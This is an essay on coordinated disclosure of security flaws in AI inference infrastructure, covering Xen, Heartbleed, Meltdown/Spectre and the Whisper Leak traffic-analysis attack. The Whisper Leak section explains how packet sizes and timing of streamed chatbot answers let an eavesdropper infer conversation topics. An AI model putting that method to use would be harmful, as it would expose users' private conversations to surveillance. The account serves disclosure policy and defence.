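# Responsible disclosure of attacks on AI inference infrastructure

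## What inference infrastructure is and how flaws are disclosed

AI inference infrastructure is the hardware, software and cloud services that run a trained AI model and return its answers. Like other computer systems, it has security flaws, and outside researchers find many of them. A researcher who finds one has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much to publish. Responsible disclosure, which most security professionals now call coordinated disclosure, means first telling the people who can fix the flaw, then telling the public later, either by agreement or when a deadline passes.

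Responsible disclosure developed around software that one company wrote and its customers installed. An answer from a language model, however, often depends on half a dozen organisations, and the one that can fix a given flaw may have no direct contact with the people whose data is at risk.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a small company sells a writing assistant that uses models run by other companies. When a user types in a question, the app sends the prompt to a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards each request to one of many inference providers. These providers host models and sell answers from them. The provider's servers check the app's access key, record the usage for billing and pass the prompt to an inference engine, the program that schedules requests and runs the model on the chips. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

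Inference engines group requests from many users into batches and keep intermediate results in memory for reuse, because handling one request at a time would leave most of an expensive chip idle. Brachfeld (2026), reporting on research at the University of Maryland, explains that this sharing creates bugs that appear only when several users' requests overlap. Conventional security tests miss these bugs because they usually send one request at a time. The barriers meant to keep customers of a shared system out of each other's data are called tenant isolation.

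The engine usually runs inside a container, a package that bundles a program with the libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. This isolation is weaker than that between separate computers, because containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system. An AI container also needs an opening in this isolation for the engine to reach the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic. The GPU has its own memory, driver and firmware (built-in software).

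Many providers rent these chips from a GPU cloud, which looks after the building, the network and the firmware that starts each server. The answer then travels back through the same companies to the user. The path can also be shorter. For example, a large AI lab may write its own engine and sell directly to the public, with no router in between.

| Layer | Who can repair a flaw there | Who depends on a warning from others |
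|---|---|---|
| Router | The router company, on its own servers | App developers and users; the providers behind the router |
| Provider's own interface and accounts | The provider, on its own servers | Routers, app developers and users |
| Inference engine | The engine's developers write the patch; every provider that runs the engine installs it | Providers, until the developers warn them or publish; routers, app developers and users |
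| Container software | Its maker writes the patch; whoever manages the server installs it | Other tenants of the server, and their customers |
| GPU, driver and firmware | The chip maker, if software can help at all; whoever manages the server installs the patch | Providers that rent the chip, and their customers |
| Server and data centre | The GPU cloud, with firmware patches from the server's suppliers | Providers that rent the server, and their customers |

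One company can fix a flaw in the router or the provider's own interface for all users at once. At the engine and the layers below it, the people who write a patch rarely run the machines that need it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, calls the supplier of a component the upstream vendor and the company that builds on it the downstream vendor. According to FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), one recurring problem is that upstream vendors do not know who all their downstream users are. This problem is especially serious for open-source engines, since anyone can download one without identifying themselves.

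Downstream companies can also miss a published fix that isn't labelled as a security fix. FIRST gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers fixed a bug in June 2015 but recognised it as a security flaw only in May 2016. Companies that had taken the whole new version were protected eleven months before those that copied in only the labelled security fixes. An inference provider that runs its own modified copy of an engine faces the same choice at every release between taking the whole new version and copying in only the labelled fixes.

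### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that somebody can exploit, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies. One such flaw, which came to light in autumn 2026, was at the bottom of the stack, in TianoCore EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of server firmware builds on. As Hackaday reported, the code that lets a server start up over the network did not properly check the length of incoming error messages because of a 16-year-old mistake.

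An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. In this case it would be a network message that made a server run the attacker's code before any of the operating system's defences had started. A proof of concept is code or data showing that an attack works, though it may be far from usable in a real attack. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. A mitigation makes an attack less likely or less harmful without removing the flaw. Here, operators could turn off network start-up on machines that did not need it. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier, in this case CVE-2026-97631, so that firmware makers, GPU clouds and journalists can refer to the same flaw without confusion.

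An embargo is the period in which people told about a flaw agree to keep it secret, and advance notice is a warning to selected operators or cloud providers during that period. The firmware embargo was supposed to last until January 2027, but it ended early because AMI, a firmware maker that builds on the shared code, published the fix. Once the researchers noticed, TianoCore had little choice but to publish its own advisory.

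Google Project Zero (2019), Google's vulnerability research team, considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix, because attackers study such changes. Developers of open-source inference engines also work in public, so their embargoes are hard to keep once a fix appears in the code.

### Three positions on disclosure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a loop in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". People in the field have answered these questions in three broad ways.

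Full disclosure means publishing everything without waiting for a fix. The best argument for it is that nobody can know whether attackers have already found the flaw, and while it stays secret they may be using it against people who could have protected themselves. Erica Windisch of Cyberdione Labs took roughly this position in October 2026 after finding 11 flaws in Tailscale, a tool companies use to link their machines into a private network, and in its open-source counterpart Headscale. Cybernews' *Tailscale zero-days spark a disclosure war before fixes land* reports that Windisch published before patches were ready, arguing that awareness would speed up repair. Help Net Security's *Tailscale fixes SSH flaws allowing lateral movement within tailnets* (2026) reports that Tailscale shipped fixes within days. Windisch had predicted this, though a private report might have produced a patch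 just as fast.

Full disclosure makes the most sense where operators can act without a patch. Tailscale's customers could narrow their access rules the same day, but a provider that rents a chip with a flaw in its circuits may have no option except to take the service down.

Non-disclosure means never telling the public about a flaw. The case for it is probably strongest for hosted services, where the company protects every customer at once by repairing its own servers, and later publication mostly helps people looking for the same mistake elsewhere. There is also a case for silence about flaws that nobody can repair, because CERT/CC acknowledges that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when those who run the system have no remedy. CISA and its partners recommend non-public disclosure for software made specifically for governments.

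For commercial and open-source software they recommend the opposite, and they discourage both blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, which are patches whose release notes omit the flaw. Fewer operators install a patch when they do not know what it repairs. When a flaw in a hosted service is kept quiet, customers never learn that somebody may have read their prompts. Secrecy also tends not to last. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* responds to those who would keep unfixed flaws quiet by noting that finders without a proper channel often go public anyway to pressure the vendor into acting.

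Coordinated disclosure gives the people who can repair a flaw a head start over attackers. Its supporters mostly disagree about whether that head start should have a fixed limit. For over a decade, members of Google Project Zero had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, it had counted 2,131 reports under that deadline, and 95 of them (about 4.5%) had become public without a patch.

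Those numbers are good evidence that vendors can move faster than they used to, but weaker evidence of what an unknown researcher could achieve, because Project Zero is backed by Google and concedes that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without deadlines. Coordinated disclosure is the norm. In a survey cited by FIRST, 92% of about 400 researchers followed some form of it and 4% practised full disclosure.

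The older name, "responsible disclosure", implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible. One of Windisch's critics drew that conclusion, writing that anyone who cannot publish with responsible disclosure is "not a researcher". The word "coordinated" describes what people do and leaves open whether they were right. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives it as the preferred term for the same thing and lists Microsoft among those who promoted it.

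Organizations still use "responsible disclosure" and "coordinated disclosure" inconsistently. CERT/CC has also distinguished the two, with the finder imposing a timetable in responsible disclosure and negotiating it in coordinated disclosure. Project Zero has used "coordinated" for policies that let the vendor choose the date, the approach its own deadlines replaced. In the broad sense now common, "coordinated disclosure" covers both negotiated dates and fixed deadlines, provided that those who can fix the flaw hear of it first.

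### Deadlines and standards

By default, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It announced this rule in October 2000 and still applies it. A vendor cannot gain time by ignoring the message, because the period starts with the first attempt at contact. CERT/CC can shorten the period if the flaw is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat, and can lengthen it if the repair requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

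The better-known norm is 90 days, largely because of Project Zero's example. From 2021 the team added up to 30 days after a timely fix, so that users could install it before the technical details came out. For flaws that attackers were already using, it allowed seven days. In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and scheduled cuts to the 90-day deadline, first to 60 days and then to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* reported that Anthropic shortened its own 90-day window the same month.

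Two international standards cover the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing remedies, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers processing and remediating the reported flaws in between (ISO, 2019). Neither sets a universal deadline. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 29147, no single fixed process applies to every case, and a disclosure timeline is an optional part of a vendor's policy (ANSI, *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018 (2019)*, 2019).

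Both standards are written for vendors, so they fit the inference stack poorly. A GPU cloud may have to install a patch on thousands of machines even though it wrote none of the flawed code. A draft replacement for 30111 would apply to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities.

FIRST wrote its 2020 guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors at once. It asks for a "reasonable" embargo without specifying its length, and for vendors to set up contacts with their suppliers and customers in advance. When there are too many parties for one finder to handle, FIRST suggests having a coordinator such as CERT/CC pass on the reports.

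Experienced organisations disagree about who should get advance notice of a flaw. CERT/CC generally informs trusted contacts who can contribute to the solution, including vendors whose own products are unaffected and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Google Project Zero by default does not share reports with affected third parties. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CISA and its partners also warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

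For inference infrastructure, the arguments for and against warning selected companies early both have merit. A GPU cloud that is warned can protect all its tenants before the flaw is published, but a competitor that isn't warned can only start responding afterward.

People who do share early usually mark the message with a label from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
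- TLP:AMBER lets recipients inform their own organisation and its clients, as far as they need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, such as security professionals, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

A GPU cloud may warn the inference providers that rent its machines about a flaw if the report is marked TLP:AMBER, but not if it is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday points out, and work only if everyone involved respects them.

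### Four meanings of "withholding"

Researchers who say they have withheld something can mean any of four things, and withholding one does not imply withholding the others. Windisch, for example, did not wait for a patch and named the affected products, but gave the exploit code only to Tailscale.

- Delaying everything. The finder publishes no details until a patch exists or a deadline passes. This need not mean complete silence. From July 2025 Project Zero announced within about a week of each report which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire, as Willis (2025) explained. FIRST recommends considering a notice of this kind when many vendors are involved, so that operators can line up staff and testing time. It would leave out even the type of flaw.

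- Publishing the flaw without the exploit. Operators learn what is wrong, which versions have the problem and what to do about it, while the steps of the attack stay private, perhaps until most operators have patched. The delay this buys is uncertain. Google Project Zero has found that attackers quickly work out the full details from the patch.

- Publishing without naming the victims. A researcher may report that several providers have a weakness and leave out which. Conventional advisories do name the affected product, because its users have to know whether to act, and naming an engine that thousands of companies run singles out none of them. A mistake in how one company set up its own service is different, since to identify the service is to identify the company. Anonymity then shields that company's customers from copycat attacks, and it also keeps them from finding out that they were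 at risk.

- Never releasing the attack code. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it said it would continue to refrain from publishing exploits, as Government Technology reported. Google Project Zero does publish proofs of concept. It argues that defenders use them to test patches and recognise attacks, and that turning one into a real attack nearly always takes substantial further work. AI has weakened the second half of that argument: Hackaday now puts the time from published details to a working exploit at hours. A diagnostic tool, a program with which operators can check their own systems for the flaw, can give defenders part of the benefit without the attack code, provided that attackers cannot rebuild the attack from the check.

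## Early warnings to cloud providers before AI: Xen, Heartbleed and Spectre

People disagreed over who should get advance notice of security flaws before AI inference services existed. Cloud companies had long rented out shared machines, and the people who fixed flaws in those machines had to decide whether to warn the companies first. Xen is probably the best-documented case, because its developers publish their rules, the names of those they warn and accounts of their own mistakes.

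### The Xen predisclosure list

Xen is an open-source hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, or guests, which a cloud company can rent to different customers. Customers can patch the operating system in their own guest but not the hypervisor. If a flaw in the hypervisor lets one guest read another's memory, the cloud company has to fix it, which often requires restarting the physical machine and every guest on it.

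The project therefore keeps a predisclosure list of organisations that receive its advisories and patches under embargo. Under Xen Project's *Security policy*, public hosting providers of any size qualify, as do companies that sell Xen-based systems and distributors of operating systems that support Xen. An organisation that runs Xen only for itself must be large, which as a rule of thumb means at least 300,000 guests. Organisations apply on a public mailing list and link to web pages that show how they use Xen and how outsiders can report security problems to them. The predisclosure list has about 75 members, and their names are public.

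By default, the security team takes one working week to prepare an advisory and gives members two more weeks before publication. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team publishes immediately. During an embargo, members may tell their customers only that an issue exists, what its advisory number is and when publication is planned.

Many of these rules grew out of an embargo that went badly in 2012. Jackson (2012) set out the timeline on behalf of the security team in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*. The team planned to publish a serious flaw, XSA-7, on 1 May. One list member wanted more time, and the team repeatedly refused. The member then recruited other members, pressured the employers of security team members and, 13 hours before publication, contacted the discoverer's employer. The member got the delay because the policy gave the discoverer control over the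 date. The fix came out on 12 June, six weeks late. From 3 May, people outside the list were asking about rumours of a problem.

The extra time had some value, because in May the team realised its original patch was incomplete, and a member testing the fix found another flaw. But some members were ready on time and had to hold back their fixes. In Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, a member of the security team blamed large corporations with slow update processes and hoped the episode would put readers off the term "responsible disclosure".

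The security team had also refused a public cloud provider that asked to receive the warning, because it seemed too small. In June 2013 the project opened the list to hosting providers of any size (Xen Project, *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*, 2013). The project took much longer to deal with the lobbying, and didn't change who controls an embargo until January 2026. Once list members have the advisory, the security team now decides on any change to the embargo date, so that members have no reason to pressure the discoverer.

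### The reboots of September 2014

In September 2014 Jan Beulich of SUSE, a Linux company, found the flaw described in advisory XSA-108. Xen imitates part of a processor for its guests, including a set of 256 registers (small storage slots). According to Xen Project's *Improper MSR range used for x2APIC emulation* (2014), the code mistakenly covered 1,024, so a guest that read the extra ones reached memory beyond the area set aside for it. According to Xen Project's *XSA-108*, an attacker who controlled a guest could crash the host or read up to 3 KiB of memory, possibly another customer's. The embargo ran until noon on 1 October.

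Amazon Web Services (AWS) began notifying customers on 24 September. The next day, Barr explained in *EC2 Maintenance Update* that AWS would restart less than 10% of its rented machines before 1 October because of an upcoming Xen advisory. AWS staggered the restarts so that customers who had spread their systems over several locations would not lose them all at once. The restarts finished on 30 September, hours before the advisory came out.

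Rackspace had less time. *Rackspace Joined Amazon in Patching, Rebooting Cloud Servers* (Burt, 2014) reports that the company had no working patch until late on Friday 26 September. Its chief executive, Taylor Rhodes, decided to restart servers over the weekend with little warning, because waiting until Monday would have left too little time to stagger the work. The restarts disrupted about a quarter of Rackspace's more than 200,000 customers. SoftLayer, a cloud provider owned by IBM, began restarting servers three hours after publication, and DatacenterDynamics reported criticism of the company for leaving its customers exposed.

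Rhodes complained that another large cloud provider had put all Xen users at greater risk by naming Xen during the embargo. The provider was evidently AWS, which had probably stayed within the rules. Members were already allowed to publish the advisory number, whose prefix, XSA, stands for Xen Security Advisory.

The publicity also alerted smaller hosts that something was coming. According to the project's change log, 27 organisations joined the predisclosure list between 26 September and 1 October, including SoftLayer, whose entry is dated 29 September. ITPro's *Why the Xen flaw NDA represents good responsible disclosure* defended the secrecy and treated SoftLayer as having been on the same list as AWS and Rackspace, but SoftLayer seems to have joined days after they did. It told customers about the coming maintenance on the 28th, so it may have known slightly before the log suggests. The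 security team had to vet all these applicants during the embargo, sometimes by searching their websites for evidence that they used Xen.

### Patching while others stay exposed

The policy in 2014 did not make clear whether members could install a fix on their own servers before publication. Some thought the rules forbade it and waited. Others went ahead, and some of those who had waited felt that this broke the embargo. The security team asked for a clear answer in Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014), which started a long argument on the project's mailing list.

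Ian Campbell (2012) had already argued against early patching on the same mailing list, after the XSA-7 affair. A Linux distributor that gets an early warning prepares an update, and all its users receive it on publication day. A cloud provider can install the fix straight away, which protects its customers before a competitor's. Campbell concluded that a predisclosure list could not be fair unless everyone was on it, and that Xen should publish to everyone as soon as it had a tested fix.

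Campbell expected this to do little harm. Attackers who already knew of a flaw could exploit it during an embargo anyway, and others would have little reason to write an exploit for something operators were already fixing. The second assumption looks much weaker now, because Hackaday estimates that working exploits can appear within hours of a flaw's details being published.

In the 2014 argument, George Dunlap, another Xen developer, saw four options: never allow early patching, always allow it, let the security team decide for each flaw, or let each cloud operator decide. Dunlap thought a ban would force operators to restart all their servers in a rush after publication and tempt some to cheat by starting early. The main argument for a ban was that an attacker might compare a patched machine with an unpatched one and work out the flaw. In a ten-minute skim of about 80 past advisories, Dunlap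 noticed none where the comparison would have given an attacker a useful new clue.

Beulich opposed any early deployment. He argued that the security team sometimes struggled to establish what a flaw could do, so it could hardly predict what a skilled attacker might guess from a patch. James Bulpin of Citrix, which sold a product based on Xen, accepted that sharing fixes more widely carried some risk of a leak. But he argued that without early patching, large numbers of systems were certain to be vulnerable on the day the embargo ended.

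The project settled on letting its security team decide. Since February 2015, every embargoed advisory has stated whether members may deploy the patch early (Xen Project, 2015). The team normally gives permission, and refuses only if a visible change in behaviour would create a significant risk that somebody rediscovers the flaw. Early patching soon became routine. Fortune (2015) reported that in December 2015 IBM and Linode, a smaller cloud provider, scheduled updates ahead of a batch of Xen advisories due on the 17th.

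This seems the better rule. A ban would leave competing providers equally exposed without making an unwarned provider's customers any safer. Those customers are at greater risk, however, if an early patch reveals the flaw. In an exchange with Beulich (2012), Dunlap had acknowledged that predisclosure might increase the risk to people outside the list until publication.

### Heartbleed: the finder chooses whom to warn

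Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone who could connect to an affected server read up to 64 KB of its memory, which might contain passwords. Xen's developers had chosen who was on their list for early warnings, but somebody warned a large internet company about Heartbleed before OpenSSL's developers knew of the flaw.

The following dates come from a Sydney Morning Herald investigation, summarised on Slashdot by bennyboy64 in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*; an email to customers, reproduced by Dissent (2014) in *Message from CloudFare concerning Heartbleed (updated)*; and a public mailing list archived by Openwall (2014).

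- By 21 March 2014, Google's security team had found the flaw.
- On 31 March CloudFlare, a company that carries web traffic for other companies' sites, fixed it for all its customers.
- On 1 April Google told OpenSSL.
- On 3 April Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. The centre passed the report only to OpenSSL.
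- Early on 7 April Red Hat, a Linux company, privately alerted several other distributors. They expected publication on 9 April.
- At 17:27 UTC on 7 April OpenSSL published its advisory. CloudFlare's blog post followed about half an hour later.

A participant in the mailing-list discussion wrote that OpenSSL had not told CloudFlare about Heartbleed and that nobody knew who had. Amazon got no warning, according to another message in Openwall's archive. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reported that Google had kept the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo. It quoted Willy Susilo of the University of Wollongong, who called the company "very selfish".

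The second discovery is a good argument against long embargoes. The flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years before two teams found it independently, within about two weeks of each other. Google could not have known how many others had also found it.

CloudFlare's announcement caused a separate complaint. Sullivan's *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, posted on publication day, said that CloudFlare had fixed the flaw the week before and that sites using it were automatically protected. Five days later, the company told customers by email that they had been safe for a week before the public heard. CloudFlare later explained in *The Heartbleed Aftermath* that it had not known it was among the few with early notice, or even what the bug was called. It had rebuilt OpenSSL without the faulty feature. A warning with very little detail can therefore be enough if it identifies what an operator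 should switch off.

CloudFlare's reassurance was also incomplete. Its fix protected customers from 31 March onwards, but attackers might have stolen encryption keys at any time in the previous two years. The company investigated that risk and eventually revoked and reissued all the certificates (files that prove a website's identity) that it managed.

In September 2014 OpenSSL told companies not to use advance notice of vulnerabilities in marketing. Computerworld New Zealand's *OpenSSL warns vendors against using vulnerability info marketing* gives the project's example of an unacceptable claim, which ended "you would have been protected a week ago." IT World Canada reported that the same policy ruled out paying for early patches.

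The rule against payment lasted less than four years. OpenSSL was looking for ways to fund its work and raised the possibility of selling support contracts that included early patches (*Early access to security issues for support customers?*, 2018). It dropped the rule in May 2018 and, in 2020, allowed advance notice for its premium support customers (*Security Policy Update on prenotifications*, 2020).

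The project kept the group small partly because notifying people could take several days of work for each release. But recipients also tested the patches, and had caught mistakes that would otherwise have required several releases in quick succession. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* still gives priority to makers of operating systems, because many affected sites get OpenSSL from them. It also lets the project notify companies with which it has a commercial relationship, and no longer contains the ban on marketing.

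### Meltdown and Spectre: months of notice for a few

Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that could let a program read memory it should not have had access to, including another customer's data on the same cloud server. Google Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later and well past Project Zero's usual 90 days. Leaks forced them to publish on 3 January instead, according to Canalys' *Cloud service providers face Meltdown and Spectre*.

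AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure knew about Meltdown and Spectre months before the public did, while smaller providers found out with the public, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Digital Journal put the largest providers' head start at 60 days or more. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system project, called this "selective disclosure" and said that smaller cloud providers had "just gotten screwed".

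DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Vultr responded by forming a group to work on the flaws together. Exoscale, Nexcess and prgmr.com joined later. Linode and prgmr.com were both on Xen's predisclosure list at the time, so the open-source project was sharing its embargoed flaws with them, but the chip makers did not include them in their own early disclosure.

Exoscale's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* says Intel's poor communication left providers with little means to prepare. A group of providers shared what they knew and dealt with the processor makers together. At the time of the update, only one of Exoscale's sites had mitigations for all the published flaws.

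On 7 January, VPSBenchmarks' *What large and small VPS Providers are doing about the Meltdown* (2018) found that smaller providers were still struggling to work out which patches to install. Google had already patched its host machines without restarting its customers' virtual machines. If disclosure had come on 9 January, the smaller providers would still have started late, but they might have had finished patches from Intel and their operating system vendors.

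### Does selective notice hold up?

The argument for selective notice is that one provider's patch can protect thousands of customers who cannot patch for themselves. If Xen had disclosed XSA-108 to everyone at once, customers of every affected cloud would have been exposed for the days it took to restart the servers. The same reasoning supports warning GPU clouds about attacks on GPU memory before those attacks are published.

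The argument is weaker for software that many organisations run themselves, because warning the big hosts leaves the others exposed. Inference engines fall in between, since a large provider may run vLLM for thousands of customers, but a hospital or a university can also run its own copy.

One objection is that warnings leak. The XSA-7 embargo lasted eight weeks after members received the advisory, and rumours spread. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted seven months and collapsed. The XSA-108 embargo lasted little more than a week, and the technical details seem to have stayed private until publication, although dozens of new members joined. These three cases suggest, but cannot prove, that the length of an embargo matters at least as much as the number of people in it. The embargoes that broke in 2026 are another reason to keep embargoes short. Quiet leaks are harder to judge because,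 as Beulich pointed out in the 2014 argument, people would notice members passing on embargoed material only by chance.

Commercial advantage is harder to remove. Xen's public criteria let a small host join its early-warning list on the same terms as Amazon. But a company that runs 1,000 guests on its own machines still does not qualify, which gives it a reason to rent from a cloud provider. After Meltdown and Spectre, Google said in *Answering your questions about "Meltdown" and "Spectre"* that public cloud users were in many respects better protected than users of traditional data centres. That may well have been true, but partly because Google had known about the flaws for months. Admitting more operators to the list would reduce this advantage, which a ban on such advertising would not remove.

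Customers might not learn that they were at risk. Silence during a short embargo is defensible. A customer who knew the details of XSA-108 could have shut down their guest, or switched to a type that the flaw did not affect if the provider offered one, but could not have repaired the hypervisor.

Once the embargo ends, it no longer gives providers a reason not to tell customers. Yet Xen's policy does not require list members to tell customers afterwards that they were exposed, or whether anyone checked for misuse. Rackspace did tell its customers and said it had learned of no data compromise, which is weaker than evidence that nobody had read their data. After Heartbleed, people who knew about the risk could change their passwords and replace their keys. A user whose private prompt leaks from an inference provider cannot change what it revealed, but if the provider tells them about the leak,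 they can still warn the people it mentions.

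## Whisper Leak: one traffic-analysis attack reported to 28 AI providers

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a flaw that comes from the way nearly all chatbot companies send their answers. Xen's developers could repair a flaw once in their own code and send the patch to everyone who needed it, but here each company had to decide whether to change its own service. After the two Microsoft researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, some providers fixed it within months, others refused, and several never replied.

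### How an encrypted answer gives away its topic

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them, because users dislike waiting for the whole text. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock icon in a browser, hides the contents of each message but adds only a small, roughly constant amount to its length.

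Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a model answers a question about Portugal. The packet carrying "Port" was 95 bytes, and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Subtracting the 91 bytes of overhead from each packet gives the token lengths, four letters and two.

Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, also sees the gaps between packets. These gaps carry information too, partly because some inference engines guess several easy tokens ahead and send them in a burst. The eavesdropper does not have to break the encryption or alter any traffic, so the user cannot notice the attack.

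To detect conversations about a chosen topic, the eavesdropper first asks the same chatbot many questions about that topic and many about other things, and records the sizes of the packets in each answer and the time between them. They use these recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then estimate how likely a stranger's conversation is to be about the topic, without recovering any of its text.

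### The first warning, in 2024

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had already told providers about a closely related attack. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the text of an answer from its token lengths alone. They trained a language model to turn a sequence of lengths into sentences, using each guessed sentence as context for the next. Against GPT-4, their model closely reconstructed 27% of opening sentences and got the rough meaning of 53%. Openings are the easiest part because chatbots tend to begin with stock phrases. Over whole answers, the rate for rough meaning fell to 38%.

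Weiss and colleagues contacted the vendors around 1 February 2024. Most patched their systems within a month, and the researchers tested the defences for them. Four vendors (Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic) did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. The researchers went public on 14 March and named all four in their paper.

Cloudflare, which had received early notice of Heartbleed ten years before, was one of the companies that responded. It runs an inference service called Workers AI and a router called AI Gateway. The researchers joined a call with its engineers and gave them a test notebook containing code to repeat the attack. Cloudflare reproduced the notebook's examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models.

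Another company might have rejected the report on those grounds, but Cloudflare added a field called "p" to each message that Workers AI streamed and filled it with a random length of meaningless text. Customers did not have to change their software. Cloudflare also padded every streamed answer that passed through AI Gateway, including answers from providers that had not made any fixes themselves.

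In its announcement, Cloudflare advised readers who were unsure about their provider to use AI Gateway. This resembles the advertising that OpenSSL tried to ban after Heartbleed, but anyone could sign up for the protection the day the attack became public.

The 2024 fixes left gaps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *NetEcho* that OpenAI and others padded traffic from their own chatbots but not from their APIs, where they relied on packing several tokens into each packet. McDonald and Bar Or ran their experiment through the APIs.

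### What the experiment measured

McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models from 11 hosts, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft itself. They chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic and had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is money laundering a crime?" They sent each version to every model 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They also inserted extra spaces at random to keep providers from reusing stored answers, which would have distorted the timing.

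For each test, the researchers held back 20 of the 100 versions, so the classifier had to recognise wordings it had not seen in training, but all 100 versions ask more or less the same thing. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that an internet provider or government could reliably identify people asking about political dissent, a much broader subject that the experiment did not test.

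McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines two measures that matter to an eavesdropper. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. The paper's text says 17, but its results table does not support that. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough for a high score.

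Nearly half the questions in the experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be in real traffic. The researchers therefore estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper would flag 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering (recall) without flagging any others (100% precision).

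This projection is much shakier than it sounds. If a classifier catches a share *r* of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, its precision at this rarity is

*r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*).

The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions. At 20% recall, the formula gives a precision of 100% if the classifier flags none of them, but below 5% if it flags one. A test of this size therefore cannot distinguish an almost perfect classifier from one whose alarms are usually false. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading.

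A determined attacker might still do better than the two researchers. When they recorded about 121,000 conversations with one model, accuracy kept rising as they added data. The attacker could also watch the same person over many conversations. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald recalled that the classifier sometimes identified the topic before the chatbot had finished answering.

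### Five months of private notice

The research began in January 2025. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the company's own vulnerability reports, helped notify the other vendors. Each notice included a detailed technical description, and vendors that asked also got a demonstration of the attack.

- June 2025: McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers.
- August: OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes.
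- September: Mistral deployed fixes.
- October: Microsoft, which had rated the risk as moderate, deployed fixes for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud.
- November: the researchers published, with Microsoft's announcement dated the 7th.

Whisper Leak reports that the researchers notified 28 providers. They also tested 28 models, so they may have notified many companies whose models they had not tested, or they may have counted models instead of providers.

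Other providers declined to fix the flaw, "citing various rationales", and several did not respond to repeated follow-ups. McDonald and Bar Or do not name these companies or explain their reasons, which would have been worth knowing because some providers may have had a better case for declining than others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack was already nearly useless against it when the target topic was as rare as it would be in real traffic. A provider in that position could reasonably decline, but one that sent single tokens and did not want to pay for the extra bandwidth would have a much weaker case.

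The researchers withheld the names but released their data-collection code, their models and a proof of concept that estimates the probability that a conversation is about money laundering. Some providers still had no fix when Live Science covered the attack in *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*.

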